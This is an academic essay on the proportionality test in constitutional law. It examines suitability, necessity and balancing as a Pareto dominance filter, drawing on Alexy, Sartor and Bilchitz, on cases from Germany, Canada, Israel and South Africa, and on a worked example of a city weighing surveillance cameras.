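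The derivation also shows that suitability is a special case of necessity, as long as doing nothing counts as an alternative. An unsuitable measure fails the necessity test because doing nothing is milder and equally effective. A separate suitability test still saves work, since a judge can apply it without searching for other measures.

### The law of balancing and the weight formula

Alexy's law of balancing, his rule for the last stage, is that greater harm needs a more important reason. In the 2003 article he sets out three steps for applying it. A court establishes how seriously the measure harms one principle, then how important it is to satisfy the competing one, and finally whether that importance justifies the harm.

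Courts commonly describe interferences as light, moderate or serious. Alexy gives the duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets, which limits tobacco companies' freedom of occupation, as an example of a light interference. A total ban on tobacco products would be a serious one. The health risks of smoking weigh heavily, so the Constitutional Court found it "obvious" that the warnings were justified.

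The weight formula puts such judgments into arithmetic:

weight of principle *i* against principle *j* = (*I*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ) / (*I*ⱼ × *W*ⱼ × *R*ⱼ)

If *i* is the right the measure restricts, *I*ᵢ is the seriousness of the interference with it, and *I*ⱼ is how seriously *j* would suffer if the state did not interfere. *W* is the abstract weight of each principle, apart from the case at hand, and *R* is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Alexy proposes scoring light as 1, moderate as 2 and serious as 4. Principle *i* prevails if the result is above 1, and principle *j* prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and the state may choose whether to act.

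Alexy illustrates the scale with a case from 1992. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered this award a serious interference with free expression, because it might make the magazine's staff less willing to go on working as they had. The first insult was one of a series of jokes about people's surnames at birth, and the court rated the harm to the officer's personality right as moderate at most. If the abstract weights and the reliabilities are the same on both sides, they cancel out, leaving 4/2 = 2. Freedom of expression prevailed, so the magazine did not have to pay for that insult. The court rated the second insult as a serious humiliation, which gives 4/4 = 1, and let the award for it stand.

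Petersen objects that multiplication and division make sense only if the numbers measure real ratios, and that an arbitrary choice of scale can decide the outcome. In the *Titanic* case, only the seriousness differs between the two sides, so any numbers that rise from light to serious give the same verdicts. The choice of scale can matter if the abstract weights also come from the three-step scale. For example, when a serious interference with a principle of low weight is weighed against a moderate interference with a principle of moderate weight, Alexy's numbers give (4 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 1, a stalemate. If serious counts as 3, the result is 0.75 and the second principle wins. If serious counts as 5, the result is 1.25 and the first wins.

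Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges. Comment on Niels Petersen* (2013), defends Alexy by arguing that a court weighing two principles only has to decide which weighs more in the case, so a ranking is enough. Borowski also thinks that the three-step scale is almost as easy to justify as a ranking and that it permits the arithmetic. The first point is sound, but it supports balancing more than it supports the formula. Multiplication is unnecessary if a judge can rank the two sides directly, and relying on it means having to defend the numbers. Alexy himself treats the numbers only as stand-ins for statements, such as "the interference with freedom of expression is serious", which lawyers have to justify by argument.

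The filter avoids this difficulty, since stretching a scale does not affect dominance.

### When a third principle is at stake

Alexy's derivation involves only two principles, but real measures usually affect more. In 2003 he wrote that the necessity test presupposes that the milder measure harms no third principle or goal, and he repeated the point in a 2014 footnote. If the milder measure does cause such harm, Pareto-optimality cannot decide the case, and balancing is required.

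Suppose that the council adds a score for its budget, again with higher numbers for better results. Deleting recordings every week needs new software and regular checks, so C is more expensive than B:

| Option | Safety | Privacy | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: recordings kept a year | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| C: recordings kept a week | 6 | 7 | 6 |

C no longer dominates B, because it is 3 points better on privacy but 2 points worse on the budget. With weights on all three values, C has the higher total only if privacy weighs more than two-thirds as much as the budget. Most people would probably still choose C, but they would be making a tradeoff, and a council short of money could disagree without making a logical error.

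This concession matters a good deal in practice because milder measures often cost the state money. Rules on storing medicines and labelling duties, for example, both need inspectors. Dominance also becomes rarer with each extra value, so a court that counts every expense will rarely find an alternative that is at least as good on every value. A court that leaves out small expenses can strike down more measures at the necessity stage, but it is then making a judgment about weights, reasonable in many cases, that a little public money is worth less than the right.

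A third principle can also keep an unsuitable measure from being dominated. Alexy defines a measure as unsuitable if it promotes none of the goals for which the state adopted it. Suppose a council installs cameras that do not record, solely to reduce robbery, and they leave robbery unchanged but make residents feel calmer. The cameras are unsuitable, but they do better than the status quo on peace of mind, so the status quo does not dominate them if peace of mind counts as a value. The two tests coincide with a check for dominance only if the measures are equal on every value other than the aim and the restricted right.

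### The necessity test protects only one side

Even with two values, the necessity test does not rule out every dominated measure. An alternative that serves the aim better and limits the right to the same degree dominates a measure, but it does not make the measure unnecessary.

Option G, better lighting alone, passes the necessity test because no milder measure is as safe. It passes even though E, which adds patrols, is safer and equally private. G also passes the balancing stage if the court compares it with the status quo at equal weights, since G totals 6.5 and the status quo totals 5. A dominated option can therefore satisfy the whole proportionality test.

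The way cases reach a court provides a good reason for this. The person who complains about G objects that it limits her privacy, but E would limit it just as much, so her right to privacy would be no better protected if the court sent the council back to choose E. It is ordinarily up to the council and its voters to judge whether the city gets as much safety as it could for the same loss of privacy.

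But this reason does not come from Alexy's derivation. He argued against unsuitable measures on the ground that P1 and P2, taken together, can be realized to a higher degree without them. The same is true of G. If safety is a principle that demands the greatest possible realization, then the principles taken together also forbid G, and the derivation yields a stricter test than the one courts apply. One can avoid this result by saying that only the right makes such a demand, and that the aim is a goal the legislature may pursue as far as it likes. Alexy's wording allows this, since he writes of measures that promote a "principle or goal". The necessity test would then follow from the demands of the right alone.

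That answer works less well if the aim is itself a constitutional right. In the *Titanic* case, the magazine had its freedom of expression and the officer had his personality right. If the regional court had chosen a remedy that restricted the magazine just as much as another but protected the officer less, he would have had reason to complain. With a right on each side, it makes sense to check whether either could be better protected without further restricting the other, much as an engineer looking for undominated options checks whether one goal can be improved without worsening another.

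Schlink's chapter on economics has a section on "asymmetric" and "symmetric" Pareto optimization in constitutional law. The terms suggest that asymmetric optimization improves one side's position while holding the other's fixed, and that symmetric optimization looks for improvements on either side. If so, the necessity test is asymmetric, and a full check for dominance is symmetric.

### Objections from Möller and Poscher

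The legal scholars Kai Möller and Ralf Poscher, whose criticisms Alexy answers in the 2014 article, deny that the proportionality test follows from the idea of a principle. Möller thinks the phrase "greatest extent possible" has misled Alexy. On Möller's view, a right requires people to realize it to the *correct* extent, and only moral argument can establish what that extent is.

Alexy replies that an interference with a right is correct only if it is justified. When a measure is unsuitable or unnecessary, there is no reason for the interference, so it cannot be correct. He agrees that balancing needs moral argument, and points out that the court had to decide whether calling a disabled man a "cripple" was humiliating before it could rate the harm as serious. His reply succeeds for the first two tests and leaves him and his critic little to disagree about there, since someone who thinks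 the correct extent of a right has nothing to do with maximizing anything can still hold that the state needs a reason for every restriction.

Möller also argues that balancing is sometimes out of place. Alexy answers that his theory can represent such cases by assigning an abstract weight of zero to a reason that ought not to count and an infinite one to a constraint that nothing may override. Giving a value zero weight amounts to taking it off the list, as the judges did with the wish to protect established pharmacists from competition. Some measures that were undominated then become dominated. An absolute constraint rules out options whether or not anything dominates them. One therefore has to decide what counts before comparing options.

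Poscher objects that one can understand proportionality without optimization. A court could forbid only *gross* disproportionality, or it could guarantee each right a minimal position. Alexy sees the first proposal as his own test with some discretion added, since a court cannot recognise gross disproportionality unless it knows what disproportionality is. He considers the second incompatible with proportionality because it would let the state interfere seriously with a right for a trivial reason, as long as the minimum remained untouched. He does not believe anyone could defend such a judgment.

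The reply to the second proposal defends the balancing stage well. If the constitutional minimum for privacy is 2, face recognition passes, even though it gives only one more point of safety than C and reduces privacy by five points. But Poscher's proposals leave open whether courts should also apply suitability and necessity. A ban on gross disproportionality could replace the third stage and leave the first two unchanged.

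A guaranteed minimum, by contrast, does not imply the filter. With a floor of 3, option B (recordings kept a year) would pass because its privacy score is 4, even though C dominates it on safety and privacy. A court needs the necessity test as well as the floor to rule out B, and Schlink's 1976 model includes both.

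## 1986 to 2025: courts and alternatives that work almost as well

On the Pareto reading, a milder alternative counts against a measure only if it serves the aim at least as well. Challengers can seldom offer one that good. More often the milder option would work slightly less well, so neither option dominates the other, and a judge who insists on equal effectiveness must let the measure pass the necessity test. If the judge rejects the measure despite this difference, they have already decided that the loss in effectiveness is small enough to accept.

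### "As little as possible"

The Canadian version of the test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). According to LawNow, police in Ontario found eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash on David Oakes in 1981. Under the law at the time, courts presumed that anyone who possessed a drug meant to sell it unless the accused proved otherwise. Oakes argued that this violated his right to be presumed innocent.

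The judges agreed. In setting out the test, they described necessity as a requirement that the means impair the right "as little as possible".

The presumption failed for lack of a rational connection, which is Canada's name for suitability. The judges thought it irrational to infer from a small amount of a drug that its owner was a dealer. This test is stricter than asking whether a measure promotes its aim at all. The presumption probably helped to convict some real dealers, so abolishing it may have slightly set back the fight against trafficking, in which case having no presumption did not dominate having one.

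The phrase "as little as possible" therefore did not decide the case, but it caused trouble in later ones. Bilchitz quotes the American judge Harry Blackmun, who said in 1979 that only an unimaginative judge could fail to think of something a little less drastic. By the end of 1986, the Canadian court had changed the requirement to as little as is *reasonably* possible. In a 1995 case about tobacco advertising, it said that a law might fail if the government could not explain why it had not chosen a "significantly less intrusive and equally effective" measure.

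The word "significantly" gives the government some leeway. Suppose a court ignores any gain in privacy of less than 2 points. In the city council example, option C (recordings kept for a week) still rules out option B (recordings kept for a year), because it is 3 points better on privacy and equally safe. But if someone proposed keeping the recordings for six days, with the same safety and 0.1 points more privacy, the court would still uphold option C. A few dominated options survive under this rule, but every option the court strikes down is dominated, so the court does not have to trade safety against privacy.

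### A fence on a mountain

In *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004), the Supreme Court of Israel reviewed roughly forty kilometres of the barrier that Israel was building to stop attackers from entering the country from the West Bank. By April 2004, the conflict had killed 900 Israeli citizens and residents and many Palestinians. This stretch ran past Palestinian villages northwest of Jerusalem, and village councils and landowners challenged the orders that seized their land.

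Along one stretch, the military commander wanted the fence to take in Jebel Muktam, a mountain that overlooks the road between Jerusalem and Modi'in. This would seriously harm the people of Beit Anan, a village of 5,500. The petitioners said the army would uproot 18,000 trees and cut the owners off from another 70,000. The commander put the number of uprooted trees at 3,500, but the judges considered the damage great even by his figure.

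Retired senior officers from the Council for Peace and Security, an Israeli group, supported the villagers and proposed moving the fence about three kilometres south, which would spare most of the farmland. They thought the southern line was easier to defend, and that a fence close to the villages, with gates for the farmers, would create dangerous friction. If they were right, their route dominated the commander's because it was better for both security and the villagers.

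The commander replied that the southern route lay on lower ground and would endanger the soldiers patrolling it. On his assessment, neither route dominated the other. The judges said that they were not military experts and gave special weight to the opinion of the officer responsible for security. Once they accepted his assessment, the commander's route passed the necessity test, because the southern route did not provide security "to the same extent", although everyone agreed that it would do less harm.

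The route failed at the balancing stage. Aharon Barak, the court's president, explained that judges at this stage can compare a measure's benefit directly with its harm, or compare the measure with an alternative whose benefit is somewhat smaller. In the second case, the measure is disproportionate if giving up a limited part of its benefit would greatly reduce the harm. The court found the route disproportionate and annulled several of the seizure orders, leaving the commander to plan a new line. In its *Comments on the Israeli Supreme Court decision of June 30, 2004* (2004), the International Commission of Jurists welcomed the ruling as the first in Israel on the legal status of the barrier.

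The city council's choice between face recognition (D) and cameras with recordings kept for a week (C) has the same structure. D passes the necessity test, but switching to C would lose only one point of safety and gain five of privacy. A judge can favor this trade without knowing the exact weights, but she has to believe that one point of safety matters no more than five points of privacy.

### A driver's licence without a photograph

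The Supreme Court of Canada faced the question again in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Alberta had put photographs on driver's licences since 1974 but had exempted people with religious objections. It ended the exemption in 2003 because it wanted every licensed driver's picture in a facial-recognition data bank, so that nobody could obtain licences in several names. About 450 people held licences without photographs, and more than half of them belonged to colonies of Hutterian Brethren, a religious community that lives and farms together. The members of the Wilson Colony believed that the Second Commandment forbade them to have their picture taken.

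Each side proposed a compromise. The province offered to photograph the members for the data bank but to reduce or remove their need to carry the photographs. This would have kept the data bank complete, and Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin thought it would reduce the impact on the members' religious freedom. The members saw no improvement, because they objected to being photographed. The two sides disagreed about whether the province's proposal was milder because they measured the effect on religious freedom differently.

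The colony asked for licences without photographs, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes". McLachlin, writing for the majority, said that courts should not take the requirement of equal effectiveness to an "impractical extreme". An alternative did not have to achieve the aim to exactly the same degree, as long as it achieved it "in a real and substantial manner".

She then rejected the colony's proposal because a criminal could still assume a licence holder's identity and make a false document, and officials would have no photograph to check it against. The colony argued that the added risk would be low because few people would ask for an exemption. McLachlin answered that the colony was still accepting *some* increase in risk, so its argument did not help at the necessity stage.

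Justice Louis LeBel, who dissented, found these passages inconsistent. If any increase in risk rules out an alternative, it doesn't matter that the alternative would achieve most of the aim. McLachlin's reasoning is consistent only if the loss was large, and she did say that the proposal would "significantly compromise" the aim.

The answer depends on how one describes the aim. Justice Rosalie Abella, also dissenting, took the aim to be fighting identity theft in general. More than 700,000 people in Alberta had no driver's licence and so were not in the data bank, so adding about 250 Hutterites would hardly matter. The province had also exempted religious objectors for 29 years without evidence of harm to the system. McLachlin took the aim to be the narrower one of protecting the licensing system, which relied on matching every licence to one person, so any exemption would leave a gap.

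In a passage that Bilchitz quotes, Barak had warned that the more specifically a court describes a law's aim, the harder it becomes to find a less drastic way of achieving it. At the extreme, if a government describes its aim as having a photograph of every driver, no exemption can be equally effective. Judges who want to apply the necessity test strictly must therefore check that the government has not written its chosen means into the aim.

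As in *Beit Sourik*, the outcome depended on balancing, but this time the court upheld the rule, by four votes to three. The majority thought that the colony could hire drivers or arrange other transport, though this would somewhat weaken its tradition of self-sufficiency, and that its members remained free to follow their religion. In dissent, Abella thought that the rule threatened the community's way of life for very little benefit.

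### Where should the weighing happen?

Barak defends the strict view of equal effectiveness. In his 2012 book, as Bilchitz reports, he writes that an alternative must achieve the law's purpose at the "same level of intensity and efficiency" and differ only in limiting the right less. If the alternative would cost the state more money, the judge should consider it at the balancing stage.

Barak's necessity test is very close to the Pareto reading, because it holds everything constant except the right. The drawback is that few alternatives qualify. Barak accepts this and treats balancing, not necessity, as the most important part of the proportionality test. Balancing can protect rights when necessity does not. In *Beit Sourik*, the villagers won at the balancing stage even though the strict necessity test did not help them. But a court that applied Barak's necessity test and followed Schlink's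 early advice to stop there would have had to let the fence stand, unless the damage left the villagers below a guaranteed minimum.

Canadian judges had long relied more on necessity. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg found no Canadian case in which the final stage, balancing, had decided the outcome, and he considered that stage redundant. Judges who hardly ever use the final stage have to do their weighing elsewhere. When Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, compared the two countries in 2007, he found language in Canadian judgments on necessity that German judges would save for balancing. He warned that Canadian judges risked "self-deception" if they made value judgments under a heading that seemed neutral, and that mixing the stages made results less predictable.

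Two years later, McLachlin's judgment drew on both approaches. The passage about a "real and substantial manner" leaves some room for alternatives that work almost as well. In another passage she follows Barak and says that a court should not water down the government's aim during the necessity test. If no milder means will achieve that aim, the court should say so and proceed to the final stage.

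LeBel, by contrast, thought that the last two stages had essentially the same goal and that judges should consider the aim, the measure and its alternatives together. In his view, an alternative might be acceptable even if it did not achieve the whole aim, because part of the judge's task was to decide how far the state ought to pursue that aim. He cited a 2007 case about immigration and national security, in which the court had accepted that other arrangements might protect secret information *sufficiently*.

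Grimm's charge of self-deception does not apply to LeBel, who openly says he is weighing. But LeBel's approach loses the main attraction of the Pareto reading, that people who disagree about the importance of security can still agree to reject a dominated measure. Under his version of necessity, they would first have to agree on how much security is enough.

### Was a label as good as a ban?

Bilchitz doubts the German court's finding that labels would protect shoppers as effectively as the ban on puffed-rice sweets. A ban prevents all confusion, but some shoppers do not read labels or cannot read them well. If the ban would prevent 1,000 mistaken purchases a year and the labels would prevent 970, the labels are less effective. Bilchitz concludes that under Barak's strict standard the court had no right to find the ban unnecessary.

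One can defend the judges if the state only had to ensure that shoppers could find out what they were buying. A clear label achieves this completely, and a shopper who ignores it has no complaint. A ban also takes something away from shoppers who like puffed rice, so labels may even serve consumers better overall. But choosing between preventing mistakes and making information available means deciding how far the state should protect careless people, and that decision has to come before any comparison of effectiveness.

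The court could have reached the same result by balancing. Each of the thirty remaining mistakes would cost a buyer the price of an Easter rabbit, while the ban closed an entire market to the manufacturers. Most people would find that comparison easy, so a judge may be tempted to call the two measures equally effective, expecting everyone to agree that the difference is too small to matter. That description does more harm when the difference affects security, as it did in Israel.

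### What tolerance does to the filter

A court might try to make tolerance precise by ignoring small differences in effectiveness. Suppose a judge disregards any loss of up to one point of safety. An alternative then defeats a measure if it is better on privacy and at most one point worse on safety. The three options that matter most are these:

| Option | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| D: face recognition | 7 | 2 |
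| C: recordings kept a week | 6 | 7 |
| E: better lighting and patrols | 5 | 9 |

C defeats D because it is only one point less safe and far more private. E defeats C for the same reason. But E does not defeat D, because E is two points less safe. This cannot happen with dominance, because if E dominated C and C dominated D, E would be at least as good as D on every value and better on at least one, so E would dominate D.

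As a result, the order of comparison matters. If the judge compares D with C first, she strikes out D. She then compares C with E and strikes out C, which leaves E. If she compares C with E first, she strikes out C, leaving only E to compare with D, and E is too much less safe than D to rule it out. D, face recognition, then survives even though it is the most intrusive option in the table.

She could avoid this by comparing every option with the original list, including the options she has already rejected. D then fails in any order. But it fails because of C, which the judge would also strike down. If the council replaced D with C and someone sued again, it would have to replace C with E. The city would then have lost two points of safety under a rule meant to allow a loss of one.

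With more options, safety could keep falling. Suppose the city could also choose measures scoring 4 on safety and 9.2 on privacy, 3 and 9.4, 2 and 9.6, and 1 and 9.8. Each would defeat the one before it, and the status quo, with 0 and 10, would defeat the last. The judge would end up rejecting every measure against robbery, despite never accepting a loss of more than one point of safety at a time.

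Unlike the strict filter, the tolerant rule also removes options that someone may have good reason to want. C and D each have the highest total in the council's table if safety has enough weight, so a judge who removes them overrules everyone who cares that much about safety.

"In a real and substantial manner" could instead mean a fixed standard for all options. The judge would decide what level of safety counts as substantial, then require the most private option that reaches it. This avoids the circularity in the order of comparison, but the result depends heavily on the standard. Raising it from 5 to 6 would change the judge's choice from E to C.

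The strict necessity test requires an alternative to provide at least as much safety as the measure under review, so the council decides how much safety it wants. If the court uses a fixed standard instead, the judge decides how much is enough. She may have good reasons for her choice, especially if the council has neglected a minority, but she is making a value judgment that the Pareto reading leaves to balancing.

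The Israeli comparison of alternatives is more careful than a simple tolerance because it requires a large gain for a small loss. If the judge excused a loss of up to one point of safety only when privacy rose by at least three points, C would still defeat D, but E would no longer defeat C because it adds only two points of privacy. Such a rule sets a rough exchange rate between safety and privacy. Barak's court applied it as part of balancing, where the parties could argue openly about the rate.

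### Less intrusive or least intrusive

Courts sometimes say that the state must choose a *less* intrusive means if one is available, and sometimes that it must choose the *least* intrusive means. *Oakes* and *Beit Sourik* both use the stronger wording. The two requirements are equivalent if courts consider only alternatives that work at least as well as the measure under review. If none of those alternatives is less intrusive, the measure is already the least intrusive option.

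Bilchitz disagrees with Alexy about how much freedom this leaves the legislature. Alexy says that the necessity test only bans unnecessary sacrifices of rights and does not demand "optimization to the highest point". Bilchitz replies that the legislature cannot adopt just any milder measure, because a court would strike that down too if a still milder one worked equally well.

Both are partly right. If the council wants exactly 6 points of safety, it must end up with C, the most private option at that level. But after a court has struck down B, the council may aim for a different level. It can choose E and accept less safety. The necessity test even permits face recognition (D), which is more intrusive than B, because D is safer than any other option. Only balancing or a guaranteed minimum of privacy could prevent that.

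The two requirements can lead to different choices once a court tolerates small losses. In the example above, C is less intrusive than D and close enough in safety to replace it. But E can replace C, so C is not the least intrusive option that would do. A court that only required something less intrusive than D would accept C, while one that kept looking for the least intrusive option would go on to E.

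The wording also affects how widely someone has to search for alternatives. This matters in data protection because an organisation can nearly always collect slightly less data or delete it slightly sooner. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. If a shop that keeps camera footage for seven days has to consider less intrusive options, it can compare a week with the three days that a regulator suggests. If it has to prove that its choice is the least intrusive, it must also rule out six days, five days and every other way of running the cameras. If an alternative counts only when it is equally effective, both duties ideally lead to the same result, but the second requires far more evidence.

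### The German formula since the pandemic

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has kept to a strict formula. On 19 November 2021 it ruled on the "federal emergency brake", a law passed that April to slow the spread of COVID-19. In districts where infections rose above a set level, people had to stay home at night and could meet only a few others in private. The complainants argued that milder rules would have been enough.

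According to the court, a measure is unnecessary if an equally effective alternative would burden the holder of the right less without burdening third parties or the general public more. The alternative must also be clearly equivalent in every respect. The judges allowed the legislature some latitude in assessing uncertain evidence and upheld both the curfews and the limits on meetings.

The condition about third parties brings the necessity test closer to a real check for dominance, because it includes Alexy's proviso that the milder measure must not harm a third principle. If weekly deletion would cost taxpayers noticeably more, a council could use this formula to defend keeping recordings for a year, and the complainant would have to win at the balancing stage.

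The demand for clear proof also favours the state. Suppose experts put the safety score of weekly deletion between 5 and 7, and the score of keeping recordings for a year at 6. The best estimate is that the two are equally safe, but nobody has clearly established this, so the longer period survives. The court is therefore unlikely to strike down an undominated measure by mistake, but people may have to put up with intrusions that achieve nothing because the evidence is poor. It is also hard to see how labels for puffed-rice sweets could have met this standard in 1980.

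De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, argues that scholars describe a more orderly test than European courts apply. Many judgments do not go through the stages in a structured way, and scholars tend to dismiss them as poorly reasoned instead of treating them as evidence of how the law works. De Hert argues that the test is open enough for judges to bring in their own preferences, which often favour the state.

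In *Shvidler* (2025), the UK Supreme Court asked whether a less intrusive measure was available without compromising the aim. Read literally, this test excludes any alternative that works less well. But judges must still decide how large a loss counts as compromising the aim, and they may describe a strict answer in tolerant language, as McLachlin did when she considered the Hutterites' proposal.

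## 2010 onwards: does the filter avoid value judgments?

To apply the necessity test, judges must first decide what a measure is for, which alternatives to consider and how badly each would affect the right. People can disagree about all of this, as the two sides did over the Hutterites' licences. Since about 2010, legal theorists have asked how much judgment suitability and necessity require, and whether any of that judgment involves weighing one value against another.

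### What a judge must know to find dominance

Sartor's formal account in *The Logic of Proportionality* starts from how far a value is realised in a situation, for instance how much privacy people have. A measure's impact on that value is how much more or less the value would be realised with the measure than if the state did nothing. He then defines dominance, which he calls Pareto superiority, by comparing impacts.

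A judge needs to know only the direction of each impact to compare a measure with the status quo. She can reject the cameras that do not record without knowing how much privacy residents lose or how much that loss matters to them. To compare two measures, she needs to know only which does better on each value.

Sartor separates how far a value is realised from how much good this does, and expects people to disagree more about the second. He also assumes diminishing returns, so a fall in privacy from 50% to 40% of the achievable maximum harms people more than a fall from 90% to 80%.

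Diminishing returns can change the result of weighing. Suppose each score in the council's table represents an amount of good equal to its square root. At equal weights, face recognition (D) then totals 2.03 and the status quo (N) totals 1.58, although N won by 5 to 4.5 on the original scores. But an adjustment of this kind, like stretching a scale, cannot make a dominated option beat the option that dominates it.

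According to Sartor, judges can compare effects without numbers because people, like rats and pigeons, have a rough sense of quantity. Rough estimates work well when two quantities are far apart, but the necessity test often involves options that serve the aim almost equally well. A judge needs to know only whether one option serves it better, not by how much, but even that is hard to tell when the difference is small. For example, she may be certain that deleting recordings every week is better for privacy than keeping them for a year, yet be unable to tell whether it is just as good for safety or slightly worse.

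Sartor also extends the two tests to cases with more than two values. In Alexy's suitability test, only the goals for which the state adopted the measure count. In Sartor's version, a measure is suitable if it promotes any other value that the law protects or any goal that the legislature may pursue. The cameras that only make residents calmer would therefore pass, if calm is a permissible goal. With this change, a measure fails the suitability test exactly when the status quo dominates it, meaning that the measure harms the right and does no good elsewhere. The drawback is that a government can defend a measure that failed to achieve its original goal by pointing to a benefit nobody had in mind when adopting it.

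### Two standards for a balanced measure

At the balancing stage, Sartor's lenient standard compares a measure with doing nothing, while his stricter one compares it with every option that protects the right better. With equal weights, option C (recordings kept a week) totals 6.5 and the status quo totals 5, so C meets the lenient standard. C fails the stricter standard because E (better lighting and patrols) gives more privacy and totals 7.

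The choice of standard makes a large difference to how much a court must value safety before it can uphold a measure. The table shows the lowest weight on safety at which each option passes:

| Option | Lenient standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| E: better lighting and patrols | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| F: cameras at a few sites | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| C: recordings kept a week | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B: recordings kept a year | 0.50 | never, if privacy has any weight |
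| D: face recognition | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A judge can uphold C under the lenient standard if she gives safety a third of the weight, but under the stricter one she must give it two-thirds.

Option B passes the lenient standard at equal weights because it ties with doing nothing. A court that compared measures only with the status quo would therefore need the necessity test to stop the city from keeping its recordings for a year. A court that applied the stricter standard would not need a separate necessity test, because a milder and equally effective alternative has a higher total under any positive weights and so defeats the measure. It would not need a separate suitability test either, since doing nothing is one of the alternatives. However, the separate tests let a judge reject B before anyone has chosen weights.

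Even the stricter standard does not require the best option. F passes when safety has 0.75 of the weight, although C then has a higher total. C is more intrusive than F, so a resident who complains about her privacy cannot cite C as an argument against F.

Sartor's caution about the stricter standard reflects a view of planning he takes from the economist Herbert Simon. People can seldom find the best plan, or recognise it when they have it, so they can reasonably settle for one that is better than inaction and no worse than any other they have found after an adequate search. Sartor suggests that courts might intervene only if the legislature's choice was an unreasonable mistake on the evidence it had at the time. The council would find it hard to defend choosing C if its own engineers had recommended lighting and patrols, but it would have a good defence if a researcher first thought of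 the idea two years later.

Sartor leaves one kind of case for later research. People sometimes call a measure unnecessary when it serves its aim slightly better than an alternative but harms the right far more. He accepts that this use of "unnecessary" needs a different definition.

### Too strong and too weak

Bilchitz proposes such a definition, after arguing that strict necessity is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong, he says, because a measure can fail when a milder alternative exists, however little the right would gain from it. His example is the duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets, which Alexy treats as an easy case. The state could instead make tobacco companies contribute to public education or a major advertising campaign. Bilchitz thinks this would probably protect health better and restrict the companies less. Even if a court rejected that alternative,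 someone could ask whether a smaller warning would have been enough.

The example is weaker than it looks. Paying for a campaign also burdens the companies, and the state could both run a campaign and require warnings, which would probably protect health better than the campaign alone. Fewer smokers would probably notice a smaller warning. If so, it is not equally effective, and the larger one passes even the strict test. The objection is stronger when the effects are hard to measure, because a slightly less effective alternative may then appear equally effective.

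Bilchitz says courts often avoid the severity of the test by relaxing something else. Canadian judges have asked only whether the government had a reasonable basis for thinking a measure necessary. Some Israeli judges have presumed a law valid until the challenger identifies a specific, clear alternative. In a 1994 cannabis case, the German Constitutional Court gave the legislature some discretion to judge what was necessary and limited its own review of that judgment.

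Bilchitz objects that such courts keep a demanding test in name while letting the legislature decide whether it has passed. He prefers a test that governments can realistically meet and that judges apply themselves. Some deference on uncertain facts is easier to justify than he suggests, since someone has to decide when the evidence is inconclusive. But he is right that judges need to explain when they will defer. Without an explanation, nobody can tell whether judges deferred because the legislature knew more about the facts or because they wanted to avoid a controversial case.

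The charge that strict necessity is too weak arises because an alternative must be as effective as the measure under review, and few alternatives are if a court takes this requirement literally. Bilchitz fears that judges will take it literally when they want to save a law and loosely when they want to strike one down. The two charges are compatible because they concern different parts of the test: how small a gain for the right can count against a measure, and how small a loss to the aim can save it.

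### Four places where judgment enters

To repair the test, Bilchitz divides it into four components and finds a value judgment in each: identifying possible alternatives, judging how well each alternative serves the aim, judging how each affects the right, and comparing the results.

A court cannot consider every alternative that is logically or even physically possible. A city could perhaps carry its residents overhead in cable cars, but this would be too expensive to be practical. If courts consider only feasible alternatives, they have to decide whether an expensive or unpopular one counts as feasible. Popularity is a dangerous criterion because a majority could defeat a minority's rights by objecting to every measure that would accommodate the minority.

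Bilchitz uses *S v Williams* (1995) to illustrate the problem. In that case, South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down corporal punishment for juvenile offenders. The state argued that it lacked the staff and facilities for other sentences. Justice Pius Langa agreed that the court had to consider the resources that actually existed, but he also thought the state should make resources available to uphold the constitution's values. The court then considered alternatives such as community service and correctional supervision. Its view of what was possible thus depended partly on how much it thought the state should spend.

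To judge effectiveness, judges must decide what the measure is for, which gave the Canadian judges much trouble in the Hutterian Brethren case. They must also decide when two results are close enough to count as equal. Bilchitz thinks judges can only estimate this qualitatively, and he adopts the Canadian formula that an alternative must achieve the aim in a real and substantial manner.

To judge how severely a measure affects a right, a court needs some idea of what the right protects and why. Some restrictions affect the core of a right and others only its edges, and a court cannot tell them apart until it has worked out what the core is. Bilchitz complains that courts often skip this step and so have no clear basis for calling one measure milder than another.

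The last component is the comparison between the measure and its alternatives. If an alternative restricts the right less but achieves the aim substantially rather than as fully as the measure, the judge must decide whether the gain for the right makes up for the loss to the aim. Bilchitz accepts that this is balancing. Under his "moderate" version of necessity, a court identifies the feasible alternatives and says openly how it judged feasibility. It keeps those that achieve the aim in a real and substantial manner and estimates their effects on the right. Then it asks whether the government's measure is the best option, considering both the aim and the right.

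In the council's case, suppose the judge decides that 5 points of safety are substantial, which leaves B, C, D, E and F. With equal weights, E is the best, so the council may not choose C. If safety has 0.7 of the weight, C scores 6.3 and E scores 6.2, so the council may not choose E. The judge has to set both a minimum level of safety and an exchange rate between safety and privacy.

### Describing the options and trading them off

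Only the comparison requires the judge to trade one value for another, and it does so because Bilchitz has relaxed the requirement of equal effectiveness. When an alternative is milder and at least as effective, the judge can prefer it without weighing the two values against each other. Bilchitz's analysis refutes the idea that necessity is a purely factual test, but it does not show that the Pareto filter needs weights.

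Two councillors can agree to reject B even if they disagree about how to weigh safety against privacy, or about how much more private C is. They will disagree about rejecting B only if one of them thinks that B is safer than C or at least as private.

Such a dispute can arise when a single score covers several things. Suppose a private company would store the recordings under option C, while the city would store them under option B. C might then protect residents better against the police but worse against commercial use of their images. Sartor would treat these as two values, so C would no longer dominate B. A judge who keeps one privacy score has to decide how much each kind of privacy contributes to it, so she would be using weights to produce the scores even if the comparison itself requires none.

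A court can reduce this risk by checking for dominance under each reasonable description of the values. If C is at least as good as B whether we measure privacy by how long the city keeps the recordings or by how many people can see them, the choice between those measures does not affect the result. This check will rule out fewer options, but people who defend the excluded options will have less to dispute.

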